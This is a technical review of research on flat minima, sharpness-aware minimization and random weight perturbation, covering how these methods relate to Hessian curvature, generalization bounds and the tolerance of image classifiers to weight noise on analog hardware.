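| Ordinary training | θ | 1 | none added |
| Loss-gradient-norm penalty | θ and θ + ρĝ | 2 | λ‖∇L‖ |
| SAM | θ and θ + ρĝ | 2 | ρ‖∇L‖ |
| RWP, one draw | θ + ε | 1 | ½σ² tr(H) |
| Two-point method, one pair | θ + ε and θ − ε | 2 | ½σ² tr(H) |

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty formula on three trained networks, including the language model BERT. The average rise in training loss over 100 noise draws differed from ½σ² tr(H) by less than 3%. For BERT, σ was between 0.007 and 0.008. At these noise levels, the second-order expansion describes the average loss well, but this doesn't show that it predicts the effect of any single draw.

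They then fine-tuned ResNet-34 on small data sets of aircraft, indoor scenes and retinal images. RWP improved test accuracy over ordinary training by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, while the two-point method improved it by 2.5, 1.4 and 4.9 points respectively. The retinal test set has only 250 images, so the 4.9-point gain is only about 12 images. The extra gradient evaluation doesn't explain the two-point method's advantage. It was still 3.6% more accurate on average when RWP averaged two independent draws, which takes the same number of gradient evaluations as one pair.

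In a larger comparison, the two-point method also produced a smaller Hessian trace than SAM on all six data sets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the trace was 13,188 after ordinary training, 9,227 after SAM and 5,244 after the two-point method. But a smaller trace didn't always come with better accuracy. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, both methods reduced the trace, yet accuracy fell from 80.0% with ordinary training to 77.0% with SAM and 78.1% with the two-point method.

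### A test of the gradient penalty with two activation functions

Dauphin and colleagues tested most directly whether these methods are equivalent. They computed the Hessian–gradient product of the penalty λ‖∇L‖ by automatic differentiation, instead of approximating it with two gradients. They compared ReLU networks with networks that use GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU and equal to xΦ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function.

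Without a penalty, ResNet-50 reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet with either GELU or ReLU. With the penalty, the GELU network improved as λ rose to 0.1, while the ReLU network got worse over a similar range. WideResNet-28-10 showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

Their explanation concerns the error-weighted part of the loss Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of the outputs. Most of these depend on the activation function's second derivative. Software sets that derivative to zero everywhere for a ReLU, so the computed Hessian–gradient product contains no information about what would happen if a unit switched on or off. A GELU bends gradually, so its second derivative contains some of this information.

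To test the explanation, Dauphin and colleagues used the family xΦ(βx), which is the GELU at β = 1 and approaches the ReLU as β grows. Its second derivative is about 0.8β at zero and is large only within about 1/β of zero. At β = 10, its value at zero is about 8, but only about 8% of standard normal inputs fall within 0.1 of zero. A few units then contribute a great deal to the product and most contribute almost nothing. As β increased, accuracy fell with the penalty but didn't change without it.

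A second experiment changed only the second derivatives. In one network, the software returned a smooth bell curve as the second derivative of the ReLU, while the ReLU's outputs and first derivative stayed the same. With the penalty, this network did nearly as well as the GELU network. Another network used a GELU with its second derivative set to zero, and it did about as poorly as the ReLU network. This is strong evidence that second derivatives caused the difference between the ReLU and GELU networks.

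It is weaker evidence for their broader idea that the error-weighted part helps training explore which units should be active. A simpler reading is that the software computes the wrong gradient for the penalty in a ReLU network. The length of the loss gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off, and the computed derivative omits the jump. The modified GELU's derivative is also wrong. This reading doesn't explain the poor results at large β, where the derivative is correct but rare large contributions make it erratic.

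SAM worked with both activation functions and performed about as well as the explicit penalty on GELU networks. It compares gradients at two points a distance ρ apart, so it can detect units that switch on or off between them. In the four-parameter network with b = −1.95, the hidden unit receives an input of 0.05, and the derivative of the output with respect to w is 1.6. If a perturbation pushes the input below zero, this derivative drops to 0. The difference between the gradients includes this change, but the second derivative with respect to w is zero and does not reflect it.

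This also explains why Zhao and colleagues' penalty improved a standard ResNet-50, which is a ReLU network, even though a gradient penalty harmed the other ReLU networks. Zhao and colleagues used a difference of two gradients, as SAM does, while the harmful penalty used exact second derivatives. The way a penalty is computed can therefore change how a ReLU network trains, even if the penalty in the objective is the same.

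### Why does plain weight noise help so little?

Dauphin and colleagues also tested whether weight noise is equivalent to a penalty on the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, the part that depends only on output gradients. They compared three methods:

- weight noise;
- a penalty on the trace of the whole loss Hessian, which they estimated as εᵀHε from a single random vector ε;
- a penalty on the trace of the Gauss–Newton part alone.

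The Gauss–Newton penalty raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Weight noise and the full-trace penalty improved it little, and the gap was clearest at large σ². The trace penalties had coefficient σ² rather than ½σ², so at the same σ² they were twice as strong as the penalty that noise implies. The doubling is unlikely to explain the result, because each method was tested over a range of strengths and the full-trace penalty was doubled too.

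They conclude that the error-weighted part helps when it guides the updates, as in the gradient-penalty experiments, but that training suffers when the objective penalizes it. The Gauss–Newton penalty avoids penalizing this part, although the second derivatives of the outputs still appear in its update. If this is right, dropping the curvature term from the analysis of weight noise is a mistake for modern classifiers, at least for test accuracy. The experiment didn't measure tolerance of weight noise, so a method that didn't improve accuracy may still have made the outputs more stable.

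Zhang and colleagues confirmed that plain weight noise helps little, but they attribute this to the randomness of each draw rather than to the error-weighted part of the trace. Their two-point method supports this explanation, because it has no first-order noise term and helped despite penalizing the full trace, including the error-weighted part. But the full-trace penalty of Dauphin and colleagues has no first-order noise term either, and it helped little.

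The two sets of experiments differ in ways that could affect their results. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on small data sets, while Dauphin and colleagues trained networks from scratch. The explicit trace penalty also needs third derivatives of the network, which are problematic for ReLUs, whereas the two-point method needs only gradients. Running both methods on the same task would help separate the effects of these differences.

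The randomness may also have a useful effect. Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, start from the known result that gradient descent with step size α on a quadratic loss diverges along any direction with curvature above 2/α. When deep networks train with a constant step size, their largest Hessian eigenvalue tends to rise to about this value and then hover there.

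Weight noise lowers the limit. Suppose each step averages the gradient over N independent noise draws, and the parameters are a distance m from the minimum of a one-dimensional quadratic loss with curvature h. The loss then falls on average only if

h < (2/α) · m²/(m² + σ²/N).

If m = σ, the limit is 1/α for one draw and 1.6/α for four. More noise or fewer draws should therefore drive training out of sharper regions. Ghosh and colleagues observed this in a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, where the largest eigenvalue fell with larger σ and rose with more draws. With full-batch training and squared error, weight noise also gave flatter solutions and higher test accuracy than ordinary gradient descent, both in that network and in a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer.

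The penalty ½σ² tr(H) can't explain the effect of N, because averaging over more draws leaves the objective unchanged. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that using two pairs instead of one improved accuracy by 1.2% on average. The results don't directly conflict, because Zhang and colleagues used small batches and compared test accuracy rather than the largest eigenvalue. But given both results, it is hard to predict from the penalty alone whether a less noisy version of RWP will find a flatter minimum.

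## Does a flat minimum of the loss mean stable outputs?

With squared error, a flat minimum means stable outputs on the training examples if the network fits them perfectly, because weight noise then raises the loss by exactly half the average squared change in the outputs. The link is much weaker for confident classifiers, and it doesn't automatically extend to new inputs. Most research on flat minima has instead tried to explain why some networks make fewer errors on new data than others.

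### The original argument for flat minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made the argument in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994). They call a minimum flat if it lies in a large connected region of weight space where the training error stays small. The weights at a flat minimum can be specified with fewer digits of precision than those at a sharp one, so the network has a shorter description. By the minimum description length principle, networks with shorter descriptions should generalize better to new data.

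The algorithm in "Flat Minima" (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) looks for weights at the center of the largest possible box of acceptable weights. It estimates the box's size from the first-order change in the outputs, not the loss. For a network with one output, each weight gets a tolerance inversely proportional to the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to that weight. For example, if the output of the network f = v·ReLU(wx + b) + c may change by 0.1 at x = 2, each of the four parameters may contribute 0.025, so the tolerances are 0.016 for w, 0.031 for b, 0.010 for v and 0.025 for c. Maximizing the volume of this box means minimizing the sum of the logarithms of the absolute derivatives, so this early method for finding flat minima penalized output gradients.

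In one experiment, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained ten pairs of networks on 200 noisy examples from a task where the best possible classifier has a 9.27% error rate. On average, the error rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than this with ordinary training, and less than 0.1 points higher with their method.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, linked flatness to batch size, the number of examples used for each training step. They trained six networks with batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training data. The large batches gave lower test accuracy on all six, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. They also gave much sharper minima. The paper measured sharpness as the largest rise in the loss, as a percentage of one plus the original loss, when each weight θᵢ could move by at most 0.001(|θᵢ| + 1). For a deep convolutional network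 on CIFAR-10, sharpness was 9 with small batches and 925 with large ones.

The loss around the large-batch minima rose steeply only in a small subspace (for example, 5% of the dimensions) and was relatively flat in most other directions. When Keskar and colleagues searched only a random subspace of 100 dimensions, the two figures for the same network fell to 1 and 25. Worst-case sharpness can therefore greatly overstate the damage from random noise.

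Batch size also affects more than sharpness. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that small-batch training moved the weights farther from their starting point than large-batch training did. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, reports that researchers later attributed the accuracy gap to the smaller number of updates in large-batch training, and closed it by adjusting that number. So the correlation between sharpness and test error doesn't establish that sharpness caused the errors.

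### What a PAC-Bayes bound guarantees

PAC-Bayes bounds limit the error on new data of a network whose weights are random. They use two probability distributions over the parameters. The prior P must not depend on the training data, while the distribution Q may, and is usually centered on the trained weights. The network draws new weights from Q for every prediction. Let ê(Q) be its average error rate on m training examples and e(Q) its average error rate on new examples from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples,

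e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P. If both are normal distributions with standard deviation σ in every direction, P centered on the initial weights θ₀ and Q on the trained weights θ, then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2σ²).

A larger σ reduces this term but usually raises the training error ê(Q). The bound is therefore lowest for a network whose training error stays low under a lot of noise.

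Suppose that training on 50,000 examples moves the weights a distance of 20, and δ is 5%. With σ = 0.2, the square root adds 22 percentage points to the training error, and with σ = 0.1 it adds 45. With σ = 0.01 it adds more than 400, so the bound is vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 100%. (Choosing the best σ after training requires a small correction, because P has to be fixed in advance.)

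Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, minimized such a bound by gradient descent, adjusting the weights and a separate noise variance for each weight. On a two-class version of the MNIST handwritten digits, their bounds on the error rate were between 16% and 22%, while the error rate measured on held-out data was about 3%. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) calls these the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks. An older method measured how far each weight could move on its own before the training error rose. Dziugaite and Roy explain that this fails in very large networks because a single weight often has almost no effect.

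A bound on test error doesn't imply stable outputs, because noise can change a classifier's scores a great deal without changing its error rate. A network can also be very stable but useless. If the four-parameter network has w = 0, b = −1 and v = 0, its output gradient has length 1, compared with 3.23 for the original network, but it returns c for every input.

The theorem also applies to the noisy network, not to the trained network without noise. To extend the bound to the trained network, Neyshabur and colleagues choose σ so that the noise moves the outputs by less than a quarter of the margin. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) instead adds a penalty for how much the loss changes when the noise is removed. In both cases, the proof requires stability, which doesn't follow from the bound on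 test error.

### The exact link for squared error

Let the training loss be

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²,

where the factor ½ is only for convenience. If the network fits every training example exactly, each target yᵢ equals f(xᵢ; θ). After any change ε in the parameters, the loss is then

L(θ + ε) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ + ε) − f(xᵢ; θ))².

The new loss is half the mean squared change in the outputs. This is true for changes of any size or direction and doesn't require a Taylor expansion.

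For small Gaussian noise, the trace of the Hessian gives the size of the change. The second derivatives of the outputs drop out at a perfect fit because the errors multiply them. Writing ∇fᵢ for the output gradient at example i, this leaves

H = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ, and so tr(H) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ‖².

To first order, noise changes output i with variance σ²‖∇fᵢ‖². Averaging over the training examples gives

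mean output variance = σ² tr(H), and expected rise in loss = ½σ² tr(H).

For the two-weight network at (2, 3) with target 6, the trace is 13, so noise with σ = 0.1 gives the output a variance of 0.13 and raises this loss by 0.065 on average.

A similar result holds for worst-case perturbations. To first order, the mean squared output change from a perturbation ε is εᵀHε, which is at most ‖ε‖² times the largest eigenvalue of H. So if that eigenvalue is small, no short perturbation can change the training outputs much on average.

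### Imperfect fits and new inputs

When the errors aren't zero, the second derivatives of the outputs also contribute to the loss Hessian, and they can make a minimum flat even though the outputs are sensitive to changes in the weights. Suppose a model has one weight, f = wx₁ + w²x₂, and two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets −3 and 3. The loss has a local minimum at w = 1, where both outputs are 1 and the errors are 4 and −2. The output derivatives are 1 and 2, so the mean squared derivative is 2.5. The second derivative of the loss is only 0.5, because the error of −2 multiplies the second output's positive second derivative. Predicting the output variance from the second derivative of the loss would give a fifth of the correct value.

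ReLU networks largely avoid this problem because, as Dauphin and colleagues note, the error-weighted part of their Hessian has a zero diagonal in practice. The trace therefore usually equals the mean squared output gradient, even when the fit is poor. The error can still change the largest eigenvalue. If the target of the two-weight network is 5 instead of 6, the trace at (2, 3) is still 13, but the largest eigenvalue rises from 13 to 13.9.

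The training loss also contains no information about the output gradient at new inputs. Suppose the four-parameter network is trained only on x = 2. Its output gradient has length 3.23 at x = 2 and 13.3 at x = 10, so the same noise moves the output about four times as far at x = 10. At x = −1, the hidden unit is off and the gradient has length 1.

If new inputs come from the same source as the training data, their average squared gradient may be similar. It could still be larger, since a gradient penalty might reduce the gradients mainly at the training examples. One can measure it on new inputs without knowing their targets, because the output gradient doesn't depend on the target.

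### Why confident classifiers look flat

With cross-entropy, the loss can be very flat while the raw scores remain sensitive to weight noise. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derive a formula that isolates the reason. They consider image classifiers whose last convolutional layer computes one score per class and averages it over the image. If h is the average input vector to this layer and pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j, the trace for one image, counting only the weights of this layer, is

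tr(H) = ‖h‖² Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

The gradient of each score with respect to its own weights is h, so its squared length is ‖h‖² regardless of how confident the network is.

With two classes and ‖h‖² = 100, the trace is 50 if both classes have probability 0.5, and 0.2 if one has probability 0.999. In both cases, noise with σ = 0.01 added to this layer's weights changes each score by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1.

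Larger weights throughout a network can make the loss flatter and the scores more sensitive at the same time. Doubling all the weights in a two-class ReLU network with three layers and no biases makes the margin 8 times as large and its gradient 4 times as long. If the right class led by 2 on an example, it now leads by 16, and the trace of the loss Hessian for that example falls by a factor of about 58,000. But noise with the same σ moves the margin four times as far.

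The decision becomes more stable under noise of fixed size. The margin grew more than its gradient, so the network tolerates twice the σ for the same chance of a changed decision. But its weights are also twice as large, so it tolerates no more noise relative to their size than before. You couldn't predict either result from the very large fall in the trace.

Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, found that a penalty on the size of the weights improved accuracy on new data but made the minima sharper by the usual Hessian measures. The experiments used handwritten digits and small photographs.

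Squared error doesn't become arbitrarily flat in this way. If the loss averages the squared errors over K outputs, its second derivative with respect to each output's bias is always 2/K, however well the network fits the data. *Flatland* (2026) finds the same difference in one block of the Hessian, where the lower bound on sharpness is 2/K for squared error and 0 for cross-entropy. In some of its cross-entropy experiments, training loss and sharpness predicted test accuracy poorly even together.

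### Rescaling a network without changing its function

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection to using flatness to explain generalization. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, multiplying the weights and biases entering that layer by a positive number α and dividing the weights leaving it by α changes neither the network's function nor its error on new data. But it does change the Hessian, and a suitable α can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large, provided the Hessian isn't zero to begin with.

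In the four-parameter network, multiplying w and b by 10 and dividing v by 10 has the following effect.

| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| w, b, v, c | 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 | 10, 5, 0.08, 0.1 |
| Output at x = 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Derivatives with respect to w, b, v, c | 1.6, 0.8, 2.5, 1 | 0.16, 0.08, 25, 1 |
| Length of the output gradient | 3.23 | 25.0 |
| Standard deviation of the output, σ = 0.05 | 0.16 | 1.25 |
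| Chance of falling below 1.8 | 3.2% | 41% |
| Sum of (θᵢ ∂f/∂θᵢ)² | 6.73 | 6.73 |

Rescaling also causes problems for other definitions of flatness. Dinh and colleagues prove that the region of low loss around any nontrivial minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has infinite volume, because it extends along the curve of rescaled copies, so all such minima are equally flat by the volume definition. For worst-case sharpness within a fixed distance, they shrink the first layer until a perturbation of that length can set it to zero, which makes the output constant. In deeper networks, rescaling can enlarge many Hessian eigenvalues at once. They couldn't construct a similar counterexample for the random-subspace measure of Keskar and colleagues.

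The objection is strong against any claim that flatness alone explains generalization. The two networks in the table make identical predictions but differ in flatness, so flatness cannot by itself determine how well a network predicts. Training may rarely produce such unbalanced weights, and flatness may still be informative about the networks that training does produce, but this would need experiments to support it.

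Despite the objection, flatness still measures tolerance to noise of fixed size, and the rescaled network is less tolerant. Noise with σ = 0.05 now pushes its output below the threshold of 1.8 in 41% of draws, because the weight v is only 0.08 and the hidden unit multiplies any error in it by 25. An engineer who expects such noise should prefer the original network, even though the two are equally accurate without noise.

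Rescaling can also reduce sensitivity, but only up to a point. With w and b multiplied by α and v divided by α, the squared gradient length at x = 2 is

3.2/α² + 6.25α² + 1.

It is smallest at α ≈ 0.85, where it equals 9.94, compared with 10.45 for the original network, so the original was already almost as tolerant of fixed noise as rescaling can make it. Rescaling a badly balanced network before deployment would make it more tolerant of such noise with no drawback. Training with weight noise can make the same adjustment by itself, as it does when it moves the two-weight network toward equal weights.

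### Measures that don't change under rescaling

The two networks are equally sensitive to relative noise. Under this noise, the output variance is proportional to Σᵢ(θᵢ ∂f/∂θᵢ)². Multiplying a parameter by 10 divides its derivative by 10, so the sum is 6.73 for both networks.

Noise scaled to a whole layer gives the same protection only if the rescaling multiplies all the layer's weights by the same factor. If one hidden unit's incoming weights become much larger than the others, the overall scale of the layer's weights increases and so does the noise on every one of them, as happens with outlier weights on analog chips.

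Adaptive sharpness applies the same idea to the loss. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, describe two versions. The average version measures the expected rise in the loss when the noise on each weight is proportional to that weight. For small noise of relative size ρ, it is

½ρ² Σᵢ Hᵢᵢθᵢ².

At a perfect fit with squared error, the sum is the average of Σᵢ(θᵢ ∂f/∂θᵢ)² over the training examples, which is 6.73 for the four-parameter network. The worst-case version measures the largest rise in the loss when the changes in the weights are limited relative to the weights' sizes.

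Both versions stay the same under the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used and under similar rescalings in residual networks, and approximately the same under those in vision transformers. They still depend on a classifier's confidence. To correct for this, Andriushchenko and colleagues also measured sharpness after dividing each example's scores by their standard deviation across classes. The resulting measure is better suited to comparing classifiers, but it no longer describes the raw scores.

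Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, derive a scale-invariant measure from the link between changes in weights and changes in features, the values that enter a chosen layer. If a layer with weight matrix W receives the feature vector h, then

W(h + Ah) = (W + WA)h

for any matrix A. A change in the features that is proportional to their size therefore has the same effect as a proportional change in the weights. In the four-parameter network, raising the hidden unit's value from 2.5 to 2.6 changes the output by 0.08, and so does raising v by the same 4%, from 0.8 to 0.832.

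This link is one reason flatness might help on new data. If new examples have features close to those of training examples with the same label, a network that tolerates small changes in the features should classify them correctly. Petzka and colleagues prove a connection to generalization under two main conditions: the training examples must represent the data well, and labels must stay constant within small regions of feature space. The measure covers only one layer, so it doesn't bound the effect of noise in all the weights. When the chosen layer is the first, the same identity relates weight noise to changes in the inputs.

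### Does flatness predict test error?

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on several large collections of networks. They compared sharpness with test error using the Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If flatter networks generalized better, the correlation would be positive.

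They found no consistent positive correlation in any of the following collections:

- Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative.
- Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, sharpness didn't identify the best models on ImageNet. On altered kinds of images, such as sketches, flatter models consistently made more errors.
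- Among 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. On one test their error rates ranged from about 45% to 95%.

A possible explanation was that these networks were too large or hadn't fitted their training data closely enough. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Sharpness and test error were strongly correlated among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, but across all the ResNets the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. Across the vision transformers, it was −0.68 for one version.

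Sharpness correlated more consistently with the learning rate than with test error. Higher learning rates generally produced flatter minima. These can accompany better accuracy when a network trains from scratch, but in CLIP a high learning rate can damage useful features from pretraining. This would explain why the correlation between sharpness and test error changes sign between settings.

The right measure of sharpness may also depend on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with the model f = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢxᵢ, where βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ is the effective weight on input i. With a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average sharpness at a perfect fit equals Σᵢ|βᵢ|, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. Low average sharpness therefore favors solutions that use few inputs, while low worst-case sharpness favors solutions that spread the weight over many. On data where only 10% of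 the inputs mattered, average sharpness correlated with test error at about 0.8.

These results are about accuracy on new data, so they don't weaken the link between flatness and noise tolerance. Average-case adaptive sharpness is defined as the expected rise in training loss under relative weight noise. A network with low sharpness in this sense tolerates that noise on its training data, even if its test error is high.

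Later work has found more exceptions in both directions. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) confirmed that flatter versions of CLIP do worse on altered images, but found that sharpness measured layer by layer was informative about models whose weights lie between the original and fine-tuned versions. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) proved that flat minima can have large errors on new data while sharp ones do as well as possible, even in convex problems, where every local minimum is a global one. It also proved that a method that tries to reduce the largest nearby loss at each step can reach a flat minimum quickly and still generalize badly.

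Taleghani and colleagues, however, report a strong positive correlation between relative flatness and generalization in convolutional networks. Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose using a soft version of the Hessian's rank, which roughly counts the directions with appreciable curvature. They describe it as reliable for networks that aren't overconfident, a restriction that fits the problem with cross-entropy.

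A measure that predicts generalization better can be worse at predicting the effect of weight noise. *Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) measures how unevenly curvature is distributed among the eigenvalues of a layer's Hessian, and reports a strong and consistent correlation with generalization. The formula divides every eigenvalue by the trace, so a layer with eigenvalues 4 and 1 in one network gets the same value as a layer with eigenvalues 400 and 100 in another. If both networks fit their data perfectly under squared error, the same noise in those layers gives the second network 100 times the output variance of the first.

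## Does training for flat minima make image classifiers tolerate weight noise?

Image classifiers trained with random weight noise lose much less accuracy when noise later disturbs their weights, though they are usually slightly less accurate without noise. SAM also helps, but mainly when the noise is small. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated noise, and it concerns accuracy rather than how much the outputs change.

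### The main experiment

Jacobson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training, RWP or SAM. They then added Gaussian noise to the trained weights, scaled to the largest weight in each filter. A filter is the group of weights that computes one output channel of a convolutional layer. Going by the paper's verbal description, a noise level of 0.07 means that the noise's standard deviation is 7% of the filter's largest weight. In a filter with 576 normally distributed weights, this is about 22% of the weights' standard deviation. The accuracies below are averages over ten noise draws and three training runs.

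| Training | No test noise | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3% | 77.2% | 72.0% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| RWP, noise 0.05 | 78.7% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| RWP, noise 0.07 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 75.2% | 70.5% | 59.4% |
| RWP, noise 0.08 | 77.1% | 76.2% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 81.2% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 64.4% | 53.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 80.3% | 79.1% | 76.8% | 66.5% | 52.9% |
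| SAM, ρ = 0.8 | 72.3% | 71.0% | 67.0% | 50.9% | 19.0% |

Weight noise of 0.07 at test time lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 32 percentage points. A network trained with noise of 0.08 loses only 16 points. It is about two points less accurate than the ordinary network when there is no noise, but more accurate under the test noise.

Training with more noise than the test applies seems to help further, but the evidence for this is weaker. At test noise of 0.07, training at 0.08 beats training at the matching level of 0.07 by 2.0 points, but the standard deviation is up to 0.9 points between training runs and nearly 3 between noise draws. At test noise of 0.02, the best RWP network beats the matched one by only 0.01 points, a negligible difference. But the advantage grows steadily with the test noise, and training with less noise than the test never beat training with the same amount.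 The strongest training noise in these runs was 0.08, so the best level for a test at 0.07 could be higher.

For each network, Jacobson and colleagues kept the training epoch with the highest test accuracy under noise. This makes all the figures somewhat optimistic, and the accuracies in one row of the table may come from different epochs. It particularly helps ordinary training, because accuracy under noise peaks and then declines while noise-free accuracy keeps rising. With strong RWP, accuracy under noise rises until training converges. Someone who trained to the end would therefore probably see a larger benefit from RWP than the table suggests.

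The shape of the noise mattered little. When the test noise followed a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than a Gaussian, the best network trained with Gaussian noise reached 68.0% at the highest noise level, and the best one trained with Laplace noise reached 68.3%.

### Why more noise than expected can help

Jacobson and colleagues support training with extra noise with a PAC-Bayes bound. For σ_train > σ_test, both small, it states that with high probability

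average loss on new data at σ_test ≤ average training loss at σ_train + h(‖θ‖²/σ_train²),

where h is an increasing function. The proof starts from a known bound in which both losses have the same noise level, σ_train. For small noise, the average loss on new data rises with σ if the trace of its Hessian is positive. The loss at σ_test is therefore below the loss at σ_train, and any upper bound on the latter also covers the former.

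If raising σ_train reduces h by more than it increases the training loss, the bound is tighter with σ_train above σ_test.

This explains why matched noise need not be best, but the bound is too loose to predict the best level. The main part of h is

√(d ln(1 + ‖θ‖²/(dσ_train²)) / (4(n − 1))).

ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images. Even if the noise were as large as the weights, this expression would be about 6.2, which is higher than the cross-entropy loss of 4.6 from guessing evenly among 100 classes. The theorem also assumes the same σ for every weight, but the noise in the experiments depends on the filter.

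A comparison on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, is more convincing. At a noise level of 0.04, the network trained with matching noise correctly classified 94.4% of the training images and 56.0% of the test images. The network trained with noise of 0.08 correctly classified only 75.3% of the training images but 59.0% of the test images. The extra noise made the network fit its training data less closely and generalize better, as other methods of reducing overfitting do.

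A flatter training loss doesn't reliably indicate that a network will tolerate weight noise better on new images. In plots for CIFAR-100, RWP with noise of 0.05 produced a flatter training loss than any of the SAM networks shown, but SAM with ρ = 0.2 or 0.3 produced a flatter test loss than RWP did.

### SAM at small and large noise

At test noise of 0.02, SAM gave the best accuracy, 79.1%, compared with 77.7% for the best RWP network. At 0.07 the order reversed, with 61.4% for RWP and 53.6% for SAM. Jacobson and colleagues found the same reversal in ResNets with 9 to 50 layers and in wider networks.

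At small noise, SAM's advantage over RWP comes mostly from its higher accuracy before noise is added. Noise of 0.02 lowers accuracy by about 1.2 points for the SAM network with ρ = 0.3 and about 1.0 for the RWP network trained at 0.05, compared with 2.1 for ordinary training. SAM is still the better choice here because the final accuracy is what matters.

SAM with ρ = 0.2 or 0.3 did best at every noise level, although one would expect stronger test noise to require a larger ρ. With ρ = 0.8, it did worse than ordinary training at most noise levels. Jacobson and colleagues attribute the poor results at large ρ to vanishing gradients. A large uphill step quickly pushes training into flat regions, where the gradient is small, and training then stalls before it reaches a low loss. In their measurements, SAM with a large ρ had much smaller gradients at the perturbed point than RWP, and its weights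 moved a much shorter distance during training.

Under RWP, the perturbed gradient was nearly perpendicular to the ordinary gradient by the end of training. Under SAM with a moderate ρ, the two gradients still shared a substantial component, so further training kept pulling the weights toward the kind of sharp minimum that ordinary training finds. This would explain why SAM's accuracy under noise peaks and then declines.

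If strong perturbations harm training early on, starting with weak ones should help. Jacobson and colleagues raised the perturbation from zero to its maximum over the first quarter of training for SAM and over a little more than half of training for RWP. Their best schedule for RWP, called quadratic, increases the noise variance with the square of time, so σ grows linearly. At test noise of 0.07, accuracy rose from 61.4% to about 65% for RWP and from 53.6% to 60.2% for SAM. The best ρ for SAM rose from 0.3 to 1.0.

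Part of RWP's gain may come from stronger final noise, because the best schedule ended at 0.1 and the constant runs went no higher than 0.08. With a maximum of 0.08, the gradual schedule reached 63.3%, so roughly half the gain came without stronger noise. On Tiny-ImageNet, the schedule also raised SAM's accuracy on the training images under noise of 0.05 from 12.8% to 51.6%. That supports the stalling explanation, because better generalization alone would not raise accuracy on the training images.

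The final check simulated analog chips with the program CrossSim, using the programming errors of two memory types. The weight errors were about ten times as large for resistive memory as for SONOS, a form of flash memory. On resistive memory, accuracy was 65.6% after ordinary training, 68.4% with the best constant SAM setting and 74.3% with gradual RWP. On SONOS, the accuracies were 79.3%, 80.3% and 78.9%, in the same order, and gradual SAM did best with 80.8%.

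The SONOS result is little evidence about noise tolerance, because the ordinary network had the same accuracy of 79.3% without any noise. Gradually increasing the perturbation also didn't help SAM on resistive memory, where its accuracy of 66.2% was lower than with the best constant setting. None of these tests used a physical chip.

### Random damage and chosen damage

SAM trains against an approximate worst-case change to the weights. Earlier work by Sun and colleagues had shown how different such a change is from random noise. They started with a ResNet-34 that had 72.5% accuracy on ImageNet and moved every weight by the same amount, either with random signs or with the signs that raise the loss fastest.

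| Change in each weight | Random signs | Signs from the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | no visible change | 62.2% |
| 0.001 | no visible change | 22.2% |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% |

So a chosen change did more damage than a random one ten times as large. Moving 100 chosen weights by 1 each reduced accuracy to 0.1%, while moving 100 random weights by the same amount had no visible effect. The normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers, were the most vulnerable. Among the remaining layers, those near the input were less robust.

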